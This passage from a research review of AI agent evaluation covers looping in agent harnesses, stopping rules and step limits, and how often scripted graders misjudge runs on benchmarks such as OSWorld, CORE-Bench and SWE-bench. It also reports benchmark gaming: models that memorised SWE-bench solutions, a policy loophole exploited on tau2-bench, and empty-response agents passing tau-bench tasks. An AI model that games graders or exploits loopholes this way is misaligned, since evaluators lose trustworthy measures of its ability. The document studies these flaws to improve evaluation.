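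On CodeGym, normalising calls changed the number of repeats found less than accepting approximate matches between results did. Chen and colleagues found 9,403 repeats in Qwen3-8B's training runs that the agent later got out of. Without normalising the calls' spacing and argument order, they found 9,294. When they treated results as equal if they were at least 90% similar, the number rose to 10,265. The extra cases may include results that differed in a small but important detail, such as a changed number.

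Exact matching is rarely practical for screenshots, because a clock or a blinking cursor changes the image. *TIDE* uses an image model to convert each screenshot into a list of numbers and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity is at least 0.999. This tolerates small visual changes, but it could also miss a meaningful one, such as a newly ticked box.

OpenHands may also miss some loops because it compares the agent's written thought along with the action. It may not flag an agent that repeats a command but gives a new reason each time, and a fluent model can easily rephrase a reason without changing its plan. However, including the thought makes false alarms less likely.

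Slow drift leaves no exact repeats. Suppose an agent has to find the cause of a bug and opens one file after another, rewriting its plan each time without getting any closer. Every call and result is new, so the counting methods don't detect the problem. A model that reads the run, as in Gemini CLI, could detect the lack of progress. This requires extra model calls, and the model can be wrong in the same ways as any other judge. It also has to distinguish drift from a thorough search, which may look the same until the agent finds the bug.

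### No alternative plan, or no notice taken?

Two agents can repeat the same action for different reasons. On the airline website, one agent keeps clicking the broken "Change flight" button because it hasn't noticed that nothing happens, and it writes each time that the form should now be open. Another agent writes that the button doesn't work, looks for a different way to change the flight, and returns to the button when it finds none.

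In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) put these cases in separate categories. They call it a planning failure if the agent can't come up with an alternative, and a failure to use feedback if the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had no effect. They labelled each run by the earliest mistake that made it fail, so repetition that followed from an earlier error didn't determine the label.

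Of 122 runs judged to be genuine failures, 36 (30%) failed because the agent didn't notice that its actions had no effect, and 20 (16%) failed because of planning loops. In one of the 36, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The exact split is uncertain because the categories are hard to apply. The two language models that labelled the runs had a kappa of only 0.41 on the type of failure, although people reviewed every case on which the models disagreed.

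Dong and colleagues suggest checking for unnoticed actions by searching each transcript for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. The check needs no model calls, but they haven't tested it against their labels, and they warn that it would wrongly flag an agent that is waiting for a page to load. It would also flag the second airline agent whenever it clicked the dead button twice in a row. A harness can count repetitions from actions and screens alone, but a person or a model has to read the agent's reasoning to find out why it repeats itself. The reason matters for the fix, because a reminder that the page hasn't changed would help only the first agent.

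*TIDE* offers indirect evidence about why agents loop. In most of the computer-use agents it examined on OSWorld, about half of the actions in loops were clicks, which fits agents that miss a button and click the same spot again. *TIDE* also found that the entropy of the models' choices was lower during loops than outside them. Entropy is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one action, and *TIDE* attributes the loops to overconfidence. Low entropy fits an agent that hasn't noticed a failure better than one that is searching for alternatives. But language models also tend to become more certain of text already repeated in their context, so the low entropy could be a result of the repetition as well as a cause.

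### Finding endless loops before the agent runs

A programmer can sometimes find a loop without running the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's source code for "infinite agentic loops", which are feedback paths that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit.

One of their examples comes from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The code sets no limit on these retries, so if the model kept returning empty answers, the program would keep calling it, and each call would cost more because the history had grown.

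IAL-Scan works in five steps:

1. It translates the code into a common description of where the program repeats something, calls a model or tool, adds to the history, sets a limit or exits. This is necessary because agent frameworks often hide their loops. In LangGraph, for example, a loop may be a connection between two parts of a workflow, with no `while` statement anywhere.
2. It connects these elements in a graph and looks for groups in which execution can get from any element back to itself.
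3. It keeps the groups that the agent can actually reach and that contain an expensive call or a growing history.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A cap on the turns of an inner agent doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit either, because the model may never take it.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews the remaining candidates and discards those that look harmless, provided the code supports its reason.

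Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The first four steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced them to 74 reports. The researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68, in 47 projects, for a precision of 92%. They confirmed a report if they found no effective limit in the code, whether or not anyone had seen the agent run forever. The most common faults were retries without a cap (17 cases), unlimited rounds of tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). All six false alarms were real feedback paths with a limit that the tool didn't recognise, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

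The number of endless loops that IAL-Scan missed is harder to estimate. Hou and colleagues also gave the 264 projects to a coding agent and to a language model that read the files one by one, then checked the places these two had flagged and IAL-Scan had not. They found seven more endless loops. IAL-Scan found at most 68 of 75, or 91%, and the true share could be much lower because nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for missed cases. The results also vary between runs. The first four steps always produced the same 340 candidates, but in two further runs IAL-Scan's language model kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

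The tool can't detect an agent that stays within its limit but makes no progress. In their CodeGym experiments, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a budget of 30 rounds per task, and the model looped in 29% of its runs even with its full history. A limit on turns ensures that a loop ends, but the agent can still waste every turn before that.

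## What do loops cost, and what should a harness do about them?

Loops waste steps and tokens, and runs that contain a loop fail much more often than runs that don't. The loops may not cause those failures, because hard tasks could produce both loops and failures. This affects how a harness should respond, since stopping a looping run is harmless only if the run was going to fail anyway.

### Loop rates and failure rates on CodeGym

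Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CodeGym, where each task gives the agent a set of functions to call. The agent submits its answer by calling `Done`, and a server checks it against an answer key. Their main agent, Qwen3-8B, attempted 300 tasks with a limit of 30 turns each. In one setting it kept its full history. In the other, the harness shortened the history whenever it passed an estimated 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). It kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and had the model summarise everything in between.

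Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 57.3% with a summarised history, and its success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. With summaries, runs that looped took 10.5 more steps on average than runs that didn't, and their transcripts were about 11,000 tokens longer.

Looping runs also failed more often. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, all with summarised histories, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of loop-free runs. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed in 48% of looping runs and 12% of loop-free runs.

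Summaries seem to cause loops mainly by deleting the record of what the agent has already done. Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call about half the time when the record of that call was missing, compared with 3% of the time when it was present.

A further test, at 150 points where the agent had looped, suggests that the call's result is the part of the record that matters most. When the history ended before the agent first made the call, the agent made it 73.7% of the time. Adding a note that it had proposed the call but not run it left the rate almost unchanged, at 73.9%. The rate fell to 29.0% when the note also gave the result, and to 16.5% with the full record.

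An agent can still loop when its context keeps a record of its past actions. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Adding a list of past actions to the summary didn't help, and 62.7% of the runs with that list looped.

### Do loops cause failures?

Hard tasks take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to loop, and they also fail more often. This could help explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's wide gap between looping and loop-free runs. Its history grew long enough to need a summary in 139 of 300 tasks. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that these longer runs made up about 83% of its looping runs but only 27% of its loop-free ones, so the comparison is largely between long runs and short ones.

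Comparing repeated attempts at the same task avoids this problem. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that fixed one Django bug in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor given only these two rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but does no better than chance within either task. When they compared attempts at the same task by the same agent, predictors based on the early part of a run scored about 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance.

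*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result for coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, a model whose inputs included a count of repeated commands couldn't distinguish failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. If early repetition often ruined a run, these predictors should have done better. But neither study isolated loops, and on CodeGym loops become much more common later in a run, too late for early predictors to detect.

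Experiments that remove loops give more direct evidence, and in one of them loops looked more like a symptom of failure than a cause. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, which cut its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% but raised its success rate only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success would have risen by about nine points if the runs that used to loop had succeeded as often as loop-free ones. The training also shortened runs from 15 steps to under five, but giving up early on solvable tasks doesn't seem to explain the small gain. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, both versions succeeded 30.1% of the time, although the untrained one took 13 steps.

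Larger models did gain. Training cut Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%, and Qwen3-14B gained about as much. Perhaps these models can make better use of the steps they save. However, two other results suggest that the gains may not come from the missing loops:

- Qwen3-14B looped even less after training on examples from Qwen3-8B's runs (9.3% of runs, against 12.3% with its own examples), but its success rate didn't improve.
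- Qwen3-8B trained only on examples from other environments still looped in 55.3% of runs, yet its success rate rose to 31.3%.

The success rate and the number of loops can therefore change independently. A cleaner test would resume many looping runs from just before the first repeat, some with the repeated call and some without it, and compare the two groups' success rates.

### Warnings, refusals and help from a stronger model

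Chen and colleagues tried several responses on Qwen3-8B with summarised histories. The loop rates below count only calls that actually ran.

| Response | Runs with a loop | Success rate | Steps per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Remind the agent | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Ask the agent to critique itself | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Refuse the repeated call | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
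| Stop the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Train the agent | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Train the agent and refuse repeats | 1.3% | 27.7% | 4.8 |

Each response that needs no training was tested once on each of the 300 tasks, so its success rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Most of the differences in that column could therefore be due to chance.

A reminder adds little overhead but had no clear effect here, and it may harm a better agent's performance. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that a prompt change that helped a weak coding agent lowered a strong one's success rate.

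Refusing a repeated call keeps it from reaching the tools but hardly changes the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues' blocker returned the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Token use didn't fall, because the model has to generate each refused call in full.

A blocker is more useful when the repeated call would cost money or change something. But it has to act before the call runs, when there is no new result to compare with the earlier one. It would block a legitimate second check on a software build, or the call that adds the second of two suitcases to a customer's booking.

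With OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, a looping agent can run one turn on a stronger model before returning to the cheap one. The software makes this switch after the agent has repeated itself a set number of times, and also tells the agent that it is in a loop. The developer can cap how often this happens in a conversation. OpenRouter's documentation gives no success rates for the feature. It also warns that if a harness blocks calls but never stops the run, a model may keep retrying until some other limit ends it.

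Handing a turn to another model also changes what the score measures. If a stronger model rescues 10 of 100 runs, the success rate is for the two models together, and the report should state how many turns each one took.

### Stopping and starting again

Stopping the run lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 3.4 points and saved about two steps per task. A harness could use those steps for a new attempt, but this often does worse than letting the first attempt finish.

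Srinivasan and colleagues replayed 147,002 recorded coding runs under different token limits. Their policy stopped unpromising runs after 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task. Letting every run continue gave a higher success rate at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 configurations. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 46.2% of tasks when its runs continued and 41.5% with restarts. A replacement run in that setting has only 55,000 tokens left and has to explore the code from the beginning.

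Restarts can work if the timing is right. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated the chances of success from continuing and from starting again at each point in a run. The agent then made 240 fresh attempts from points where the estimates favoured a restart, using only the budget left at that point. It succeeded in 39% of them, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. When judge models chose the restart point instead, expected success fell or stayed about the same. A loop detector doesn't estimate these chances, so detecting a loop is weak grounds for a restart.

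Saving a stopped run's work may also help. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a result from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* in which passing the run's code edits to the next attempt raised success from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, takes its examples from the agent's own runs. In the run where the agent had to count clusters of servers, it kept searching for the next unvisited server and only later marked the one it had found as visited. DeLoop pairs these two actions as alternative next steps for the history up to the repeat. The repeated search is rejected, and marking the server is preferred. In general, the preferred action is the first later step that makes a different call and isn't itself a repeat.

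A standard technique called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history, $y^+$ is the preferred action and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an action the probability $\pi_\theta$, and the original model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.05 for Qwen3-8B. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected repeat, with both measured against the original model.

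The method needs no answer key or judge model, and it can use failed runs, which supplied 83% of Qwen3-8B's 8,000 pairs. It does need the rejected actions. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the preferred ones, it still looped in 37.7% of runs.

Much of what the trained model learned was to submit an answer when it would otherwise have kept looping. At 250 points where an agent had looped, it repeated the call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. The biggest change was that it called `Done` in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. It didn't simply copy the recoveries in its training data, since it chose the recorded recovery no more often than before.

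Only teams that can modify the model can use training, and training produces a different agent. An evaluation harness that must score an agent as it stands can only let a looping run continue or intervene.

### How a stopping rule enters the score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the detector flags 20 of the runs. If those 20 continue, 4 recover and pass. Of the other 80, 60 pass. Suppose an unflagged run takes 12 steps on average, and a flagged run takes 30 if it continues or 12 if the harness stops it.

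| | Flagged runs continue | Flagged runs stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | 64 | 60 |
| Success rate | 64% | 60% |
| Total steps | 1,560 | 1,200 |
| Steps per pass | 24.4 | 20.0 |

The agent is the same in both columns, but the stopping rule lowers its success rate by four points. The rule can also change a ranking, since a second agent that never loops and passes 62 tasks would rank below the first if flagged runs continue and above it if they stop.

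Stopping still makes each success cheaper. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give the general condition. Let $g$ be the share of the running cost that stopping avoids, $m$ the cost of the monitor as a share of the full running cost, and $r$ the share of successful runs that the rule stops by mistake. Then

$$\frac{\text{cost per success with stopping}}{\text{cost per success without}}=\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

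and stopping saves money per success whenever $g > m + r$. In the example, $g$ is 360/1,560, or 23%, $r$ is 4/64, or 6%, and a simple loop detector costs almost nothing. Each success costs 18% less. A company that pays for the computing might accept that trade, but a published success rate shows only the four lost points.

The size of the loss varies widely. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped a run whenever the model itself predicted that it couldn't finish the task, which saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose in advance what share of successful runs to keep, such as 90%.

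A target like that can fail on new tasks. Liang and colleagues trained a small model to predict failure in coding runs and set its threshold to stop at most 5% of successful ones. With the same agent and threshold, the model stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on a subset of SWE-Bench Pro. This would have lowered the agent's success rate from 72.0% to 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 67.6% to 48.8% on the SWE-Bench Pro subset. One likely reason is that successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro are longer, so the model checks them more often, and one high score ends a run.

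### Step limits

A step limit is also a stopping rule, and every harness needs one. The tighter the limit, the more it favours agents that work quickly over those that keep trying and eventually succeed. Success rates on *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research agents, rose when the limit went from 5 tool calls to 10, partly because fewer runs ended at the limit. The benchmark was therefore partly measuring speed at 5 calls. Raising the limit again to 15 added little.

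The limit can even affect whether an improvement is visible. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after training and found that training helped only when the agent had plenty of turns. Under tight limits it gave no advantage, even on tasks that could still be solved within them. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that rankings of language models also change with the number of tokens they may generate.

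Coding agents often keep working long after they have fixed the bug. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) found this in *Termination Lag* by testing every version of the code that an agent produced during a run. Most of the extra steps went on checking the work, but in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed the tests. A harness can't prevent this by stopping at the first correct version, because that would give the agent the benefit of hidden tests that it wouldn't have in real use.

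Success rates from harnesses with different step limits are therefore hard to compare, even for the same tasks and model. Cim and colleagues used limits of 100, 150 and 250 steps for different models and benchmarks. That is reasonable for studying when agents stop, but it would be a poor basis for ranking them.

### What to report beside the success rate

A report should give the loop rate, with the definition behind it, and the reason each run ended. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, provide a good model for the second part. They ran 15 models in OpenHands, with 72 runs per model, and assigned every run exactly one reason for ending:

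| Reason | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Agent submitted its work | 823 |
| Agent replied without calling a tool | 165 |
| Loop detector stopped the run | 35 |
| Total output limit | 23 |
| Reply cut off before any action | 12 |
| Limit on requests to the model | 11 |
| Unreadable tool call | 11 |

All 1,080 runs stay in the denominator, and the harness grades each one on the state it left behind. A reader can use the counts to work out the largest effect the loop detector could have had. One small model accounted for 10 of the 35 stops, so even if all 10 runs would have recovered, its success rate would rise by at most 14 points. The counts can also reveal problems unrelated to loops. One model passed no tasks, and most of its runs had ended because the server didn't recognise the format of its tool calls.

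In the example with 100 tasks, a reader told only that the harness stopped 20 runs can infer that the success rate without stopping would be between 60% and 80%. The team can get a more precise estimate by letting flagged runs continue during the evaluation and recording the flags. OpenRouter's detector has an "observe" setting that could do this. The team would then see that 4 of the 20 runs recovered, although with so few runs the 95% interval for the recovery rate is 8% to 42%.

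How a harness should handle loops depends on what the score is for. If a product stops agents that loop, its evaluation should stop them in the same way, because customers will get the agent with that rule in place. If the purpose is to compare what different agents can do, it is better to let runs flagged as loops continue to a common limit.

The team can also report success at several turn limits without rerunning the agent. *OfficeTown* (2026) does this by giving each saved run a score of zero before the turn on which it ended and its final score from that turn on. On one benchmark, this showed that a version of the agent with a higher final score needed more turns than its rival to reach 50 points. The method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may not be true if the agent knows how many turns it has left.

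## How often do scripted graders give the wrong verdict?

Scripted graders fail some correct runs and pass some incorrect ones, and these mistakes are common on several well-known benchmarks. When researchers rechecked runs that scripts had failed, they usually found about 10% to 20% had actually succeeded. Estimates of how many passing SWE-bench patches are wrong range from about 11% to 20%. The rates differ a lot between benchmarks because each script has its own assumptions about what a correct result looks like.

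### Successful runs that scripts failed

Dong and colleagues based their study of failure types on an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The benchmarks were OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images), WorkArena (office tasks in the business software ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions that an agent answers by searching the live web). The team drew the runs at random from public records and spread the sample across different agents.

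Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each read every run with its screenshots and labelled it as a genuine failure, a false rejection, a broken task or unclear. Without seeing the models' answers, two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The other 46 runs kept the models' shared label.

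| Benchmark | Runs | False rejections | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| **All** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **15.3%** |

Of the recorded failures, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10% to 22%). False rejections made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks made up 4.7%. Another five runs were unclear.

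WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, such as a list of the five posts in a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. AssistantBench's tasks had stopped working. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. OSWorld had both problems. One of its tasks required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.

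The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Finding five wrong verdicts in 23 runs is compatible with a true rate from 10% to 42%, and finding none in 24 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 14%. The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude found wrong verdicts in 8% and one human group found them in 20%, though this set deliberately included the hardest cases. Without screenshots, the two models found 8 and 6 false rejections instead of 14 and 10, so an audit that relies on text logs will probably miss many.

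Dong and colleagues sampled only runs recorded as failures, so their audit can't show how often the scripts accepted failed runs. It also doesn't give the false rejection rate, because it left out the successes that the scripts had passed.

Cui and colleagues checked the scripts' passes and failures on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, because they needed reliable labels to test their judge model. They reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no false acceptances. Two annotators reviewed the runs that the scripts had failed. For the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, one annotator marked 37 as successes and the other marked 35, and they agreed on 34. Cui and colleagues kept the script's verdict where the annotators disagreed.

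The scripts had given this agent a success rate of 55.9% on 361 tasks. Adding the 34 successes raises it to about 65%. Roughly 21% of the recorded failures were therefore false rejections, and the scripts had rejected about 14% of the agent's real successes. The causes were mundane:

- The agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with a shell command, but the script expected it to use the settings menu.
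- The agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among others, but not that combination.
- A task asked for a new column in a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only at column C.

The last case is arguable, since most people would expect the new column to go next to the others.

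False rejections seem to make up a larger share of recorded failures for strong agents than for weak ones. Cui and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that human review raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent than Claude, from 22% to roughly 29%. That would mean about 9% of its recorded failures were wrong, less than half the share for Claude. A weak agent fails mostly because it can't do the tasks. As agents improve, those failures disappear, but the ones caused by faulty graders remain.

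### CORE-Bench: a better harness and a corrected grader

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after bug fixes and a switch to a less constrained scaffold. This makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from correcting the grader. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives the intermediate step:

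| Agent harness | Grading | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% |

The new harness, Claude Code, accounts for 36 points of the increase and the corrected grading for 17. But an older model, Opus 4.1, scored higher with CORE-Agent (51%) than with Claude Code (42%).

Many of the grading errors came from a sensible attempt to allow for random variation. The benchmark's designers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a fourth run. The usual formula for three runs is

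$$\bar{x}\pm 4.30\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the results and $s$ is their standard deviation. If the code gives exactly the same number every time, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. Any rounding then counts as an error. Anthropic's example is an answer of "96.12" that failed because the grader expected "96.124991…".

Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one reading. Kapoor's team checked the agent's answers by hand and marked them correct on eight tasks. They dropped a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. Few of these faults were visible when the best agents scored about 20%, because agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

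The team applied the manual corrections to only one agent. On the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a score of "95.5% w/ manual validation", while all the other entries have only automatic scores. Some of those scores would presumably rise if they were manually corrected too, so the 95.5% isn't comparable with them.

Later results also make the effect of the harness less certain. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks, ten of them new. On this version, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a gap of eight points, compared with 36 on the original. Some failures that seemed to be caused by the old harness may have come from faulty tasks, although the tasks and model settings differ and CORE-Agent may also have changed.

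### When the instructions and the grader disagree

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, told agents in several tasks to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. According to Anthropic, models such as Claude that aimed for the stated score failed, while models that ignored it and kept optimising did better. An error like this can change a ranking because it penalises agents for following instructions closely.

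The grader was less clearly wrong about the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in τ²-bench's airline policy. The airline might well agree with the verdict, since the agent is supposed to represent it and whoever wrote the policy probably didn't intend the loophole. A team has to decide whose idea of success the task represents before calling such a verdict a false rejection.

Mismatches between instructions and grader were one of OpenAI's two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had run its model o3 on every problem 64 times and audited the 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

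- **Narrow tests** (35.5% of the audited problems) require a particular implementation. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails at once.
- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for work that the description doesn't request. One problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.
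- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

The audit covered the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, an agent could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure further progress.

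OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem description and the exact fix when given little more than a task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of Django, a framework for building websites.

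The two faults make each other worse, because a narrow test fails a programmer who solves the problem independently but passes a model that has memorized the original solution. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found far fewer false rejections on the same benchmark. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a rejected patch for only one problem. The results are compatible because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct fix, while METR counted rejected patches that a maintainer would accept. A patch that fails a narrow test can also be wrong. METR's sample is small, and the true share of problems with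 a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 18%.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found the same types of fault. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers marked 249. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, judged SWE-Bench Pro's verdict to be wrong in about a third of the trials it reviewed.

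### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can miss mistakes those developers never considered.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests instead, 7.8% of the passing patches failed, which alone lowered the agents' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

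They then looked for errors that the developers' tests couldn't catch. A language model compared each agent's patch with the human one and wrote tests that one would pass and the other would fail. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 such patches by hand and found 22 were certainly wrong. From this sample, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which had inflated success rates by about six points.

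In one example, SymPy rejected ordinary points in a plane with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, but only when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers, whereas the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The patch removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

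*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches among those that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, and 176 on SWE-bench Lite. Even a few errors can matter at the top of a leaderboard. Amazon's coding agent led SWE-bench Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. Seven of Amazon's passing patches were wrong, compared with three of devlo's. Without those patches, the two agents tie at 268 solved problems.

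The highest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They strengthened the tests in two stages:

1. A program identifies the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it. A language model writes tests for any of those lines that the existing tests never run.
2. A language model writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass the original tests. Whenever one of them also passes the improved tests, the model writes a new test to catch it.

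Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejections are debatable. One problem asked for a change in how Django starts a database's command-line program. The new method accepts only text passwords, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches crash when the password is a number, which is a real bug. But the request was only to switch to the new method, so a critic could call the added test too broad.

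Any test written by a model that can see the human solution may reject other correct solutions. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by having a model find and loosen tests that depend on details of the human patch. They also check the tests against alternative patches that at least two of three language models consider equivalent to the human patch. Some errors may remain, and stricter tests may account for some of the gap between their 20% and Wang and colleagues' 11%. The two studies also looked at different agents.

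METR applied an even stricter standard by asking four maintainers whether they would merge each patch into the project. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which were which. They accepted 68% of the human patches. Even after METR adjusted for that rate, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the model patches that passed the tests.

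The rejection rate overstates how often the tests were wrong. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests were wrong to accept them. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark wasn't meant to measure. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review.

### Passing without doing the task

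In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench's airline tasks with an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that never replies therefore passes the database check, and gets the full reward if the task requires no particular information in its messages.

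Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found seven in which a positive grade didn't reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, compares the output of an agent's program with that of a correct one on randomly generated inputs. The inputs weren't varied enough, and the benchmark overestimated success by 31 points.

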